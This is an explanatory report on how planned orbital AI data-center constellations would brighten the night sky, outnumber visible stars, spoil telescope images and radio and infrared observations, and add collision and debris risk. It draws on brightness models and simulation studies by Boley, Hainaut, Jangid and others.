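In March 2026, Marcy calculated in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* how bright a single five-gigawatt data center would be. At 25 percent efficiency, it would need about 15 square kilometers of panels, equal to a square nearly four kilometers on a side. That is about 140,000 times the panel area of a Starlink Mini.

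Marcy assumed that brightness would rise in proportion to area, which would make the data center about 13 magnitudes brighter than a Mini. With Minis at magnitudes of 6 to 7.5, the data center would have a magnitude of roughly −5 to −7, several times brighter than Venus. At an altitude of 550 kilometers, the array would appear 0.42 degrees across, nearly as wide as the Moon, and people could see it in the blue sky before sunset.

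The calculation assumes that the operator dims the structure as well as SpaceX dims its Minis; without that dimming, it would be brighter. It also assumes that a huge array reflects light in the same way as a small satellite. Marcy expects the main panels to face the Sun and most of the light that reaches the ground to come from beams, joints and the computing modules. These parts may not grow in proportion to the panels, so the estimate could be off by a magnitude or more in either direction. Even if the array were five magnitudes fainter than estimated, it would be as bright, or nearly as bright, as the brightest stars.

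Such a structure could be visible even in the middle of the night, not just in twilight. *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (2026) estimates that an array of 16 square kilometers would reflect about 730,000 times as much light as the 22 square meters of panels on a Starlink V1.5, a difference of 14.7 magnitudes. The full Moon is about 14 magnitudes fainter than the Sun, so an array lit only by the full Moon would be about as bright as a Starlink in full sunlight.

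The same five gigawatts would take about 42,000 satellites like AI1 if the data center were divided among separate satellites, as in the current applications. Each would be roughly magnitude 5 if SpaceX dimmed them as effectively as its Minis. Splitting up a data center replaces one dazzling object with a very large number of faint ones, without reducing the total light much. An operator could then try to make each one too faint to see with the naked eye.

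### SpaceX's goal and the astronomers' reply

In its March filing, SpaceX calls dimming a "core design criterion" for its orbital data centers and sets a goal of magnitude 7. It says it is testing ways to shade the chassis, radiators and arrays or turn them away from the Sun. It is also refining computer models that predict how light reflects from each surface, and it has begun coordinating with the National Science Foundation, NASA and the Rubin Observatory.

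The American Astronomical Society replied a week later that most current Starlinks miss the same target, and that SpaceX had not published the results of its models or shown that it could dim much larger satellites. It also objected to the target because the satellites would fly well above 550 kilometers. The IAU limit requires satellites to be fainter at higher altitudes, and it rises from magnitude 7.2 to about 7.65 over the range in SpaceX's March filing, 686 to 1,002 kilometers. A magnitude 7 satellite in the highest of these orbits would be 1.8 times as bright as the limit allows.

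Earlier promises are another reason for doubt. Boley and colleagues cite a 2020 SpaceX update as an example of an operator aiming for magnitude 7, and write that some operators with that goal have since called it unrealistic. Other operators never adopted the goal. AST SpaceMobile, which is building a constellation of very large phone satellites, plans to adjust its operations rather than design its satellites to meet the limit.

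SpaceX's goal remains voluntary. According to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026), the FCC said in its November decision that effects on astronomy are outside its jurisdiction. Astronomers can test the company's claims once the first AI1 satellites fly. SpaceX plans to put computing hardware on some Starlinks before then, but those satellites will reveal little about AI1's brightness unless they also carry its large arrays and radiators.

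## What people would see at night

Starmind's satellites would fly between about 550 and 1,000 kilometers up, so 800 kilometers is a fair middle value for counting how many a person would have overhead. If a fleet at that height covered the globe evenly, 5.6 percent of it would be above the horizon at any moment. To count only the satellites higher than an angle e, first find the distance to the farthest of them, as an angle θ at Earth's center:

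θ = arccos(R × cos e / (R + h)) − e

The share of the fleet within that distance is (1 − cos θ) / 2. For satellites more than 30 degrees above the horizon, θ is 9.7 degrees and the share is 0.7 percent.

| At 800 km, evenly spread | Above the horizon | More than 30° up |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 satellites | 56,000 | 7,000 |
| 50,000 satellites | 2,800 | 360 |
| Stars brighter than magnitude 6 | 1,700 | 850 |

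The number of visible stars depends on how faint an eye can see. allAfrica's *A Million New Spacex Satellites Will Destroy the Night Sky* puts the number in an unpolluted sky at just under 4,500, and Boley and colleagues count about 4,000 down to magnitude 7. A million satellites would far exceed either figure. In *SpaceX plan for 1 million orbiting AI data centers could ruin astronomy*, Barentine estimates that there could be tens of thousands of star-like moving objects at once, which agrees with the simple count. With a fleet of 50,000, the numbers of visible satellites and stars would be roughly equal across the whole sky, but stars would clearly outnumber satellites higher up.

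The even spread leaves out shadow, brightness and the layout of the fleet. Half of SpaceX's satellites would fly in the shell that stays within about 30 degrees of the equator. That band covers half of Earth's surface, so these satellites would be, on average, twice as dense there as if they were spread evenly around the globe. They would be densest near the band's edges, at about the latitude of Cairo, Delhi and Houston. The other half of the fleet would fly in the dawn-dusk rings.

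### Why astronomers expect a ring

Every operator that wants constant sunlight needs nearly the same orbit. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, says in *An artificial 'Saturn's ring' of satellites could soon fill the sky* that operators can fit so many satellites in only by stacking them at different heights above the day-night line. From the ground, they would appear "all in one plane, really close together" and move the same way.

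A ring concentrates satellites over the people beneath it. When a ring at 800 kilometers passes overhead, a person sees 55 of its 360 degrees, or 15 percent of its satellites. If the satellites were spread evenly around the Earth, the share would be 5.6 percent. For satellites more than 30 degrees above the horizon, the share is 5.4 percent for the ring and 0.7 percent for an even spread. The rings in SpaceX's filings hold about 600,000 satellites, so about 90,000 could be above the horizon at once around six in the morning and six in the evening.

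SpaceX and Blue Origin both plan two rings that cross above the equator at a shallow angle and are farthest apart near the poles. Lawler says people near the equator would see an X of crawling satellites, while people farther north would see two separate bands, one in the morning and one in the evening.

The more closely operators align the orbits, the sharper the bands look. Boley and colleagues modeled a tight version, with every orbit in a ring aligned, and a relaxed version, in which orbits vary by up to 10 degrees either way, in line with the tolerances in the filings. At an altitude of 800 kilometers, that variation would stretch the band over the equator from about 30 degrees above the eastern horizon to 30 degrees above the western one. The relaxed rings would therefore cover much of the sky instead of forming a line across it.

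The satellites in Lewis's ring would look like separate moving points rather than a solid ring like Saturn's. Each would take 15 minutes to cross the sky and, when overhead, would move roughly the width of the Moon, about half a degree, each second. A satellite the size of AI1 would hide a star for about a hundredth of a second, too briefly to notice. A structure four kilometers wide would travel its own width in about half a second at orbital speed, so it would hide a star for about that long, not the several seconds Marcy expects.

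The same article describes the ring as brighter than the full Moon, but that brightness includes light from the 50,000 mirrors that the company Reflect Orbital wants to fly to light up solar farms after dark. The data centers alone would not be brighter than the full Moon, even without any dimming.

### What Boley and colleagues modeled

An August 2026 preprint by Boley and colleagues is the most direct test of whether satellites could outnumber stars. They simulated three fleets, at the full size given in the fleets' applications, with two separate computer models that gave consistent results. Each model places the satellites in their orbits, removes those in Earth's shadow, and calculates how bright the rest would look from a chosen latitude, date and hour.

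- Blue Origin's Project Sunrise has 51,600 satellites in two crossing rings, from 500 to 1,800 kilometers up.
- SpaceX's fleet has about 1.2 million, in the rings and shell described above.
- Cowboy Space's Stampede has 20,000 in a single ring between 700 and 1,000 kilometers. This ring runs 48 minutes behind the day-night line, so it stands highest at about seven in the evening.

For all three, they modeled each satellite as the undimmed matte sphere described earlier, with an area of 800 square meters. This may underestimate the brightness of Stampede's satellites, since a sketch by Cowboy Space implies that each has about 4,800 square meters of solar panels.

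The table shows their results for the tight rings, seen from latitude 30 degrees north or south in midwinter, at 6 p.m. for the first two fleets and 7 p.m. for Stampede. Each column gives the number of objects above the horizon that are brighter than the magnitude in its heading.

| Fleet | Magnitude 0 | Magnitude 3 | Magnitude 5 | Magnitude 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 5,100 | 66,000 | 98,000 | 110,000 |
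| Project Sunrise | 280 | 4,400 | 7,100 | 7,700 |
| Stampede | 320 | 1,300 | 1,700 | 1,800 |
| Stars | about 1 | 56 | 500 | 1,700 |

Unless the satellites are dimmed, even Stampede, the smallest fleet, would add as many visible satellites to the sky as there are visible stars. SpaceX's fleet would put about five satellites in every square degree of sky, or one in each patch the size of the full Moon. The relaxed rings give nearly the same totals.

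The widely reported claim that satellites could outnumber visible stars a hundredfold comes from these counts. The ratio depends on how dark the site is. SpaceX's satellites would outnumber the stars by about 65 to 1 for a person who can see to magnitude 6, and by nearly 200 to 1 under moderate light pollution, where the limit is about magnitude 5. A hundredfold is a fair middle figure, but it assumes a worst case in which the whole fleet flies and SpaceX does nothing to dim it. SpaceX already dims its Starlinks and says it will dim its data centers.

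The table also overstates how visible the faintest satellites would be. At 6 p.m. in midwinter at that latitude, the Sun is only about 11 degrees below the horizon, and the twilight is still too bright for a person to see the faintest stars or satellites.

### What dimming would change

The same counts can be used to estimate the effect of dimming every satellite equally. Dimming by three magnitudes, a factor of 16, would turn a satellite of magnitude 3 into one of magnitude 6. The 66,000 SpaceX satellites in the magnitude 3 column would still be visible under a dark sky, outnumbering the stars by almost 40 to 1. Dimming by six magnitudes, a factor of 250, would leave 5,100 SpaceX satellites visible, three times the number of stars. Project Sunrise would drop to 280, far fewer than the stars.

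Today's Starlink Minis fall between these two cases. They send down about a fiftieth as much light per square meter as the model assumes. At that brightness per square meter, an AI1 at 800 kilometers would be about magnitude 4.5 overhead but fainter than magnitude 6 when it was less than about 30 degrees above the horizon, so people would see a ring only while it was high in the sky.

A visual simulation also suggests that dimmed satellites would be hard to see. Scientific American's *Orbital data centers could transform our night sky forever* reports that when Shane Ross, an engineering professor at Virginia Tech, rendered the fleets with reflections measured from real Starlinks, the brilliant rings became faint, scattered pinpricks, barely visible in the evening light. Ross's undimmed version shows 500,000 SpaceX satellites from Blacksburg, Virginia, 80 minutes after sunset. At an equinox,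 a ring at 800 kilometers would by then be only about 15 degrees above the horizon, so satellites dimmed like Minis should be hard to see. Half an hour after sunset, they would be higher and more noticeable, but the sky would also be brighter.

The astronomers writing in allAfrica had earlier modeled 65,000 internet satellites, with brightness calibrated to real Starlinks, and found that one in 15 visible points of light would be a satellite, or one satellite for every 14 stars. At that ratio, a million such satellites would add about as many points of light as there are visible stars. A million data centers, each several times larger than those satellites, would outnumber the visible stars unless their operators made them considerably dimmer per square meter than the satellites in the model.

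Whether the satellites would brighten the background sky also depends on dimming. Without it, the SpaceX satellites in the model would together give at least as much light as a half Moon, enough to wash out the faintest stars and much of the Milky Way. Dimming them fiftyfold would cut their light to about 2 percent of that level.

### Latitude, season and hour

A ring at 800 kilometers stays above the horizon until Earth's rotation has carried the observer about 27 degrees away from it. Marcy calculates that for a ring at 500 kilometers, the angle is 22 degrees and the ring takes about 90 minutes to sink from overhead to the western horizon. The ring takes longer to set at higher latitudes because rotation carries people there around a smaller circle.

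The next table gives evening times for a simplified ring that passes exactly over the poles at an altitude of 800 kilometers. The table uses solar time, in which the Sun is highest at noon. The morning pattern mirrors the evening one.

| Latitude | Top of ring sinks below 10° | Ring sets | Full darkness, midwinter | Full darkness, midsummer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 7:15 | 7:50 | 7:20 | 7:20 |
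| 30° | 7:30 | 8:10 | 6:30 | 8:40 |
| 45° | 7:50 | 8:40 | 6:10 | 10:20 |
| 60° | 8:40 | 10:25 | 5:40 | never |

In midsummer at 30 or 45 degrees latitude, the ring sets before the sky is fully dark. In midwinter at 45 degrees, it is up in a dark sky for about two and a half hours each evening and the same length of time before dawn. Beyond about 63 degrees, part of it never sets. In the full model by Boley and colleagues, the views are also worst in winter, and near the poles tens of thousands of SpaceX satellites could still be brighter than magnitude 5 at midnight. At sunset, that many could be visible from almost anywhere on Earth in any season.

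Jangid and colleagues disagree with Boley and colleagues about the season. In their model of the view from the Rubin Observatory, at 30 degrees south, the fewest satellites in dawn-dusk orbits are visible in July, the local winter. They compared dates with the Sun about 21 degrees below the horizon. The geometry seems to support Boley and colleagues, because with the Sun at that angle, a ring that follows the day-night line would still be about 30 degrees above the horizon in midwinter but would already have set in midsummer. Earth's shadow somewhat reduces the number of satellites visible in winter, since it covers part of one of SpaceX's two rings around the solstice.

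The shell adds satellites that the table does not include. Hainaut (2026), in *Large or bright satellite constellations*, simulated how the million-satellite fleet would look from Paranal, an observatory in Chile at about 25 degrees south. In the simulation, more than half the sky still had sunlit satellites 1.3 hours after the end of twilight.

At the equator at an equinox, no satellites from a fleet at 1,000 kilometers would be visible for about four hours around midnight. The last to go dark would be those just above the horizon in the Sun's direction, which lose sunlight four hours after sunset, when the Sun is about 60 degrees below the horizon. A satellite overhead goes dark when the Sun is half as far below the horizon. Barentine's expectation that the satellites would be visible "probably all night long" fits the application as Sky & Telescope describes it, with altitudes up to 2,000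 kilometers, better than the lower orbits in SpaceX's later filings.

### Compared with city light

For most people, streetlights have already done more damage to the night sky than a fleet of well-dimmed satellites would. A person can see about 1,700 stars from a dark site but only about 500 from a moderately light-polluted one. In a bright city, where perhaps only stars of magnitude 3 or brighter are visible, the number falls to about 56. According to Hainaut, light from cities and industry can brighten the sky by orders of magnitude and affect it hundreds of kilometers away. A fleet of 60,000 satellites that met the astronomers' brightness limit would add only about a ten-thousandth to the natural glow of a dark sky.

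City light hides stars, while satellites mostly add moving points among them. City light lasts all night and all year, but towns can dim their streetlights and people can escape the glow by driving far enough. Towns have no control over satellites, and Gaspar Bakos, an astronomer at Princeton University, told Scientific American that the satellites' effect is "truly global, with no place to retreat from them".

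Who would lose most depends on how much operators dim the satellites. If they did nothing, even people in cities would easily see tens of thousands of satellites, along with a few dozen stars. If they dimmed them as SpaceX dims its Minis, city dwellers would notice little apart from occasional flashes. The loss would then fall on rural communities that still have dark skies, many of them in poorer countries, and on amateur astronomers who travel to see the stars. Early evening is also when families and school groups are most likely to look at the sky.

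High-latitude communities would be affected for the most hours. Boley and colleagues give the example of Inuvik in northern Canada, at 68 degrees north, which stays in twilight or darkness all day at the December solstice. Project Sunrise's rings alone would be in its sky for all 24 hours. These communities are small, so the most people would be affected in the tropics and subtropics, which lie beneath both the shell and the rings.

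### Animals and cultures that use the stars

Some animals navigate by the night sky. Planetarium experiments have shown that young indigo buntings, which migrate at night, learn to find north from the point around which the stars turn. Other experiments have shown that some dung beetles use the Milky Way to roll their dung in a straight line.

A bright ring could plausibly confuse such animals. Boley and colleagues expect undimmed rings to be more prominent than the Milky Way, and they would appear in the hours after sunset, when many birds begin their nightly flights. A beetle's eye separates faint points less well than a human eye, so a beetle might see a dense ring as a continuous band of light. The magnitude 7 limit would not necessarily protect animals, because astronomers chose it for human eyes and telescope cameras.

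But this is inferred from how the animals navigate, and the evidence that satellites actually harm them is weak. Scientific American says only that light from large constellations "could" disrupt animals that rely on dark skies, and cites no experiment. *'Reckless' space-based data centers lack environmental review, drawing criticism* (Gohd, 2026) reports that environmental and scientific groups want federal reviews of the projects. Reviewers could commission the missing experiments, for example by having researchers project moving satellites onto a planetarium dome and watch whether the birds still find north. Until someone does that work, possible harm to wildlife is worth researching but hard to predict.

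The kind of cultural loss is easier to establish than its size, which no one has measured. People in many societies have used the stars to keep calendars, tell stories and find their way. Traditional Pacific navigators steer by the points where known stars rise and set, close to the horizon, which is also where most of the satellites would be. A trained navigator could tell a moving satellite from a star, but would have to find the star among many satellites. Boley and colleagues mention consequences for high-latitude communities, and Marcy writes that the change would reach cultures that had no part in building the data centers. These are astronomers' remarks, not studies of the people concerned. Researchers would need to ask those communities which stars they use, and at what hours and seasons.

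### When the ICEF sentence would be true

The sentence that Novelly quotes from the ICEF roadmap claims that satellites could be the most visible points of light, and that this could last for much of the night in much of the world. The first condition is much easier to meet. The table shows how large a fleet with SpaceX's layout would have to be to match 1,700 stars around dusk in midwinter at 30 degrees latitude. Most rows scale Boley and colleagues' counts, but the row for the Minis uses the ring geometry above.

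| Dimming compared with the model | Rough magnitude overhead at 800 km | Fleet that would match the stars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20,000 |
| 16 times | 3 | 30,000 |
| 50 times, like today's Minis | 4.5 | 50,000 |
| 250 times | 6 | 400,000 |
| 700 times, the astronomers' limit | 7.4 | none, apart from flashes |

SpaceX might launch enough satellites for any of the first three fleets by the mid-2030s if Starship succeeds. These fleets are smaller than the earlier estimates for an even spread because the rings concentrate satellites overhead at dusk. Satellites could therefore rival the stars at dusk long before Starmind reached a million, unless SpaceX dimmed them much more than it does now.

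The claim that the satellites would dominate the sky for "much of the night" holds in winter at middle and high latitudes, if they are dimmed little or not at all. At 45 degrees latitude in midwinter, a ring at 800 kilometers would be above the horizon for about nine of the night's 15 and a half hours, although it would be low in the sky for part of that time. In the tropics, and in summer at middle latitudes, the satellites would dominate mostly in the first and last hours of the night.

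If the satellites were dimmed as much as the Minis, the ring would fade from view once it sank to about 30 degrees above the horizon. In midwinter, that would happen around 6:45 p.m. at 30 degrees latitude, after about 15 minutes of full darkness, and around 6:55 at 45 degrees, after about 45 minutes. In the tropics and subtropics, some satellites in the shell would be visible for another hour or so. A large fleet could still outnumber the stars near the start and end of the night, but most people would see none of its satellites in the middle of the night.

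## What telescopes would lose

A satellite too faint to see with the naked eye can still spoil a telescope image. In his June slides, Tyson writes that many satellites in low orbit are 100 million times brighter than the faint objects the Rubin Observatory looks for.

A satellite that crosses a telescope's field of view during an exposure leaves a bright trail that hides whatever lies behind it. Satellites also brighten the sky background, because the air scatters their light and some instruments blur faint trails into a general glow. This brighter background hides the faintest objects across the whole image.

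Astronomers can also mistake a brief glint for a discovery. Scientific American reports that in 2017 researchers thought they had seen a gamma-ray burst, a high-energy flash from a distant galaxy, but it was sunlight reflecting off a piece of space junk.

### Why a brighter sky means longer exposures

A telescope camera counts light as electrons. Suppose a faint galaxy adds S electrons per second and the sky behind it adds B. After t seconds, the galaxy has contributed S × t electrons, but the total count varies at random by about the square root of (S + B) × t. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

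SNR = S × t / √((S + B) × t).

When an object is much fainter than the sky background, its signal-to-noise ratio is about S × √(t / B), where S is the rate of light detected from the object, B is the rate from the sky, and t is the exposure time. To keep the same ratio under a brighter sky, an astronomer has to lengthen the exposure in proportion to B. According to Hainaut, artificial light adds less than 1 percent to the natural sky brightness at the best observatory sites, and 10 percent is too much for a leading observatory.

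| Rise in sky background | Exposure needed for the same result | Drop in signal-to-noise ratio if the exposure stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times as long | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 5% |
| 100% | 2 times | 29% |
| 300% (about a half Moon) | 4 times | 50% |
| 1,000% | 11 times | 70% |

Debris adds light too. *Space debris contributions to night sky brightness* (2026) estimates that by 2035 small fragments could add 3 to 20 percent to the sky's natural brightness, and that the faintest galaxies might need up to 34 percent more exposure time. Both figures look too high. The study puts the fragments' glow at magnitude 25.2 per square arcsecond at worst, compared with 21.5 for a dark sky, which makes the glow only about 3 percent as bright as the sky. The study describes the exposure figure as an upper bound, because its noise calculation leaves out the natural sky.

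### The European Southern Observatory's simulation

The broadest study of both kinds of damage is by Olivier Hainaut, an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory (ESO), the intergovernmental organization that runs the Very Large Telescope at Paranal in Chile. News reports date it to either March or July 2026. Gough (2026), in *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers*, says it was published in March, but the paper lists 30 March as the day the journal received it. ESO's *Beyond the limit* (2026), a press release of 1 July, describes the paper as accepted. The journal's notice a day later, Astronomy & Astrophysics' *Beyond the limit* (2026), still lists it as "to be published", so the journal published it in July at the earliest.

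ESO has a stake in dark skies, and it protested when the FCC approved Starmind. But Hainaut has not always been alarmed by satellites. The BBC's *Europe's major telescopes 'can meet satellite challenge'* reports his earlier finding that ESO's telescopes could manage with 26,000 more satellites.

In the new study, Hainaut uses each fleet's orbits to calculate the average number of sunlit satellites in each patch of sky above the horizon. He starts with each satellite's standard magnitude, which is its brightness when directly overhead at 550 kilometers, and adjusts it only for distance. He assumes that every trail crosses the whole image and spoils a strip five arcseconds wide (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). To calculate the scattered light, he adapts a formula for moonlight, which he checked against the known brightness of the moonlit and starlit sky.

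He applied this method to five planned internet constellations, SpaceX's million data centers, AST SpaceMobile's large phone satellites and Reflect Orbital's mirrors. The table gives the main results for a time about an hour and 40 minutes after sunset. In each range, the first figure is for a telescope pointing straight up, and the second is for one pointing 30 degrees above the horizon on the Sun's side of the sky.

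| Fleet | Standard magnitude | Very Large Telescope image lost | Rubin image lost | Scattered light, compared with the natural sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,526 internet satellites | 7 | 0.1–0.6% | not given | 0.01–0.02% |
| 1 million data centers | 7 | 6–16% | 1–3% | 0.1–0.15% |
| 1 million data centers | 6 | not given | 39% to all | 0.3–0.4% |
| 1 million data centers | 5 | not given | all | 0.7–0.9% |
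| 3,000 phone satellites (hypothetical) | 2 | 0.01–0.04% | 2–6% | 0.04–0.06% |
| 50,000 mirrors | −4.3 | 0.2–0.7% | 31% to all | 200–300% |

The figures for the Very Large Telescope are for FORS2, a typical camera on a large telescope. Its image is 360 arcseconds across and loses 1.4 percent of its area to each trail. About four trails would cross a five-minute exposure taken straight up, and more than eleven if the telescope pointed lower in the sky.

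The widely quoted loss of 28 percent, or about 20 trails, is the peak. It occurs about two and a half hours after sunset, when the camera points at the part of the sky where the satellites are most crowded. The loss stays above 1 percent for most of the night, falling below that only when the Sun is more than 60 degrees below the horizon. At Paranal, that happens for about four hours on a winter night, two hours in spring or autumn, and not at all in summer. For comparison, the telescope loses less than 3 percent of its data to equipment failures and about 10 percent to bad weather.

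The estimated losses later in the night are probably somewhat too high, because Hainaut simplified by spreading the satellites in SpaceX's dawn-dusk rings evenly around the globe. Those rings would be above Paranal's horizon mainly in twilight.

Dimming the satellites would do little for a camera like FORS2, because even those that meet the brightness limit leave clear trails. Hainaut finds that keeping the losses within 3 percent means keeping the total in orbit below about 100,000 satellites, all at magnitude 7 or fainter. He says in the press release he would "prefer 50 000". The planned internet constellations would take up nearly two thirds of the 100,000, leaving room for about 35,000 data centers. If Starship succeeds, Starmind alone could pass that number by the mid-2030s.

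### Why brightness matters more for Rubin

The Rubin camera photographs a patch of sky more than three degrees wide, so an ordinary trail spoils only a small share of each image. With satellites at magnitude 7, Rubin would lose 1 to 3 percent of a 15-second exposure, or about twice that with the 30-second exposures it now plans. Brighter satellites saturate the detectors and set off ghost images. At magnitude 6, the loss would be 39 percent straight up and 162 percent lower in the sky, where trails would ruin the average pixel more than once. Based on this result, ESO warns that most images from a camera like Rubin's could be unusable for several hours a night if the satellites are even slightly too bright.

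If SpaceX dimmed an AI1 as effectively as it has dimmed its Starlink Minis, the AI1 would be about magnitude 3.7 on Hainaut's scale, brighter than any of the data centers he simulated.

Hainaut counts each saturating trail as the loss of a whole Rubin image, which is a harsh assumption. Jangid and colleagues instead discard a strip 20 arcseconds wide around an ordinary trail and 100 arcseconds wide around a saturated one. They discard whole detectors only when a satellite brighter than magnitude 2 crosses them. Their typical satellite is much fainter, near magnitude 6, yet they still find average losses of 5 to 10 percent near twilight. Their method makes little allowance for ghost images elsewhere on the camera, so the true loss probably lies between the two estimates.

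In the year that Jangid and colleagues simulated, an average of about 20 percent of images would contain at least one sunlit satellite, but on some nights more than 80 percent would. The trails would be heavily concentrated in twilight, when the median image would have about 100 of them. The worst image of the year would lose 96 percent of its pixels.

A much smaller fleet would still do considerable damage. With a tenth of the satellites, the average twilight loss would be about 2.3 percent, and the worst image would lose 87 percent. Scientific American cites simulations in which just 40,000 satellites in low orbit would leave trails in at least a tenth of Rubin's images and in most of those taken at twilight.

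*The Impact of Artificial Space Objects on Optical Astronomy* (2026) uses 32 million brightness measurements from 2025 to calculate how often satellites, rockets and debris spoil an image. It finds that with a million satellites, nearly all images a few degrees wide could be compromised for several hours each night, even with exposures of only a few seconds.

### Whether the sky would glare like a half Moon

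Tyson estimates that a million satellites would brighten the sky about as much as a half Moon does, which would rule out most of the Rubin Observatory's science. Hainaut estimates far less scattered light, at 0.1 to 0.15 percent of the natural sky's brightness.

In his moonlight model, a full Moon adds about 39 times the natural brightness of the sky. A half Moon gives about a twelfth as much light, so it would add about three times the natural brightness. Tyson's estimate is therefore 2,000 to 3,000 times as high as Hainaut's.

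Most of the gap comes from the assumed brightness of each satellite. Tyson assumes magnitude 0 instead of 7, which makes each satellite more than 600 times as bright. A half Moon is about magnitude −10, so 10,000 satellites of magnitude 0 would give as much light. At full size, Starmind would have about 7,000 satellites more than 30 degrees above the horizon, though some would be in shadow. Tyson also includes newly launched satellites waiting in low orbit, which might add another 10 to 25 percent of a half Moon's light. His estimate is therefore roughly right, but only for satellites of magnitude 0.

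If SpaceX dimmed AI1 as effectively as its Minis, the scattered light, calculated by Hainaut's method, would be 2 to 3 percent as bright as the natural sky. This would exceed the 1 percent standard for the best sites, but it would lengthen exposures by only 2 to 3 percent instead of fourfold.

The effect on spectrographs would be larger. These instruments split light into its colors, so a passing satellite often leaves too little light in any one color to register as a trail. Its light then adds to the background. Hainaut finds that a million data centers would add 0.6 to 1.5 percent to a spectrograph's background at magnitude 7 and 4 to 10 percent at magnitude 5.

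Jangid and colleagues calculate that the background could rise by more than 1,000 percent near twilight on a moonless night, a much higher figure than Hainaut's or Tyson's. For satellites of the same typical brightness, Hainaut finds an increase of less than 0.4 percent from scattered light. Part of the difference probably comes from timing and layout, since the Jangid model includes the rings that crowd the twilight sky. It also includes some very bright reflections, and its total may count direct light that Rubin would record as trails. These differences may not explain such a large gap, so the higher figure needs an independent check.

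Trails and a brighter background also make each other worse. Hainaut explains in Laser Focus World's *How many satellites and mirrors lighting up the night sky* that a brighter sky calls for a longer exposure, which gives more satellites time to cross the image. If the background rises by a share p and trails spoil a share f of each image, the telescope time needed grows by a factor of

(1 + p) / (1 − f).

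If the sky were 3 percent brighter and satellite trails covered 16 percent of the image, an astronomer would need about 23 percent more time to make the same observation, mostly because of the trails.

### Asteroids near the Sun

Some near-Earth asteroids spend most of their time closer to the Sun than Earth is. From the ground, they never appear far from the Sun, so astronomers have to look for them low in the sky during twilight. Satellites are also brightest and most numerous in that part of the sky at that time.

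To find an asteroid, astronomers photograph the same area several times and look for a point that moves. Suppose a search needs two clean images of the asteroid on each of three nights. If satellite trails cover a tenth of each image at random, the chance that the asteroid is clear of them in all six images is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. If they cover a twentieth, the chance is 74 percent. Further searches would find many of the missed asteroids, but each delay would shorten the warning for any on course to hit Earth.

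Jangid and colleagues find heavier losses in the evening than before dawn. Searching more in the morning would therefore help somewhat, but an asteroid on the evening side of the Sun may not appear in the morning sky for weeks or months.

### Radio and infrared astronomy

A satellite in Earth's shadow reflects no sunlight, but it still transmits radio signals and gives off heat. Radio and infrared telescopes would therefore face interference even in the middle of the night.

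A radio telescope can pick up a satellite's beam when pointed at the satellite, and more weakly when pointed elsewhere. A satellite's electronics also leak unintended radio waves. SpaceX's plan to use lasers as its main link should reduce deliberate radio transmissions, but not leaks from the 120 kilowatts of chips on each satellite. About 56,000 of Starmind's million satellites would be above a radio telescope's horizon at any time of day or night.

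SpaceX already shares data with the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory so that the observatory's telescopes can avoid observing when Starlink satellites pass overhead, according to Scientific American. Space data centers might be too numerous to avoid in this way.

Heat from the radiators is the problem for infrared telescopes. A surface at 35 °C glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 9.4 micrometers, in a band of infrared light that passes through the atmosphere and that astronomers observe from the ground. An operator can make a radiator look dimmer by keeping it out of the Sun, but the radiator still has to give off the chips' heat. Boley and colleagues warn that the fleets could create persistent regions of infrared and radio emission in the sky.

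The rings could be especially harmful to telescopes in Antarctica, where the rings would stay above the horizon all day. These telescopes use the dry air and months of darkness to study subtle signals such as the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

### Telescopes already in orbit

The planned data centers would orbit above the Hubble Space Telescope, so they would cross its view much as they would cross the view from the ground. *Satellite Streaks in HETDEX* (2026) cites simulations of the proposed constellations in which satellites contaminate more than a third of Hubble's exposures and over 96 percent of the images from next-generation space telescopes.

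Scientific American's *It’s time to speak out against the unchecked growth of satellite megaconstellations* gives a higher figure for Hubble, reporting that with about half a million satellites, essentially every observation would be contaminated by at least one. The lower figure is more plausible because Hubble's narrow field of view catches fewer trails. The James Webb Space Telescope is far beyond the satellites, about 1.5 million kilometers from Earth.

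### What astronomers can do about it

Software can find satellite trails and mask them so that the spoiled pixels don't affect a measurement, but it can't restore what was behind them. Astronomers can take another image of a distant galaxy, but they may have no other opportunity to observe the first hours of an exploding star.

Masks also miss trails too faint to detect, and Jangid and colleagues warn that these could still distort estimates of the sky background. Such errors matter for surveys like Rubin's, which combine measurements of very large numbers of galaxies, because averaging reduces random errors but not a consistent bias. Satellite light is even harder to remove from spectra. *Satellite Streaks in HETDEX*, which examines a survey that takes spectra across whole patches of sky, warns that this light can get into catalogs of stars and galaxies and bias their measured properties.

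Astronomers can also schedule observations around satellites. *Mitigation of Satellite Impact on Observations* (Hainaut, 2025) describes a planning tool for a sky with about 70,000 satellites. The tool calculates the density of satellites in some 30 orbital shells instead of following each satellite, which makes it about three million times faster and lets it update every few seconds. Changing the order or timing of observations could greatly reduce the number of satellite trails.

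Telescopes can avoid satellites only while there are enough gaps to aim for. Jangid and colleagues consider dodging individual satellites practical for at most a few thousand bright ones. They also mention that future telescopes could close a fast shutter as each satellite passes, but in twilight the shutter would have to close for about 100 satellites in a 30-second exposure. With a million satellites, the best remaining time to observe would be the middle of the night, which is already in demand and can't be used to find asteroids near the Sun.

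Telescopes far beyond low Earth orbit would avoid both the trails and the brighter sky. The cheap rockets that orbital data centers depend on would also make them cheaper to launch. But space telescopes are much smaller than the largest ones on the ground, and astronomers can't easily repair them or fit new instruments. ESO's Extremely Large Telescope, now under construction in Chile, will have a mirror 39 meters wide, six times the width of Webb's. Webb would have to observe a galaxy for about 36 times as long to collect the same amount of light.

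## Collisions and debris

Satellites in low Earth orbit cross one another's paths. Two that meet at a right angle approach each other at about 10 kilometers per second, more than ten times the speed of a rifle bullet. A one-kilogram fragment at that speed carries about 50 million joules, as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. Marcy compares this with a rifle shot, which carries roughly 3,000 joules.

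The 2025 conference paper *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* (Lewis and Kessler) uses the rule that a fragment striking at 10 kilometers per second can shatter a satellite up to 1,250 times its own mass. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026) reports that SpaceX has given the mass of a Starmind satellite as three tons, a ton more than its product page implies. A 2.4-kilogram fragment could therefore shatter one.

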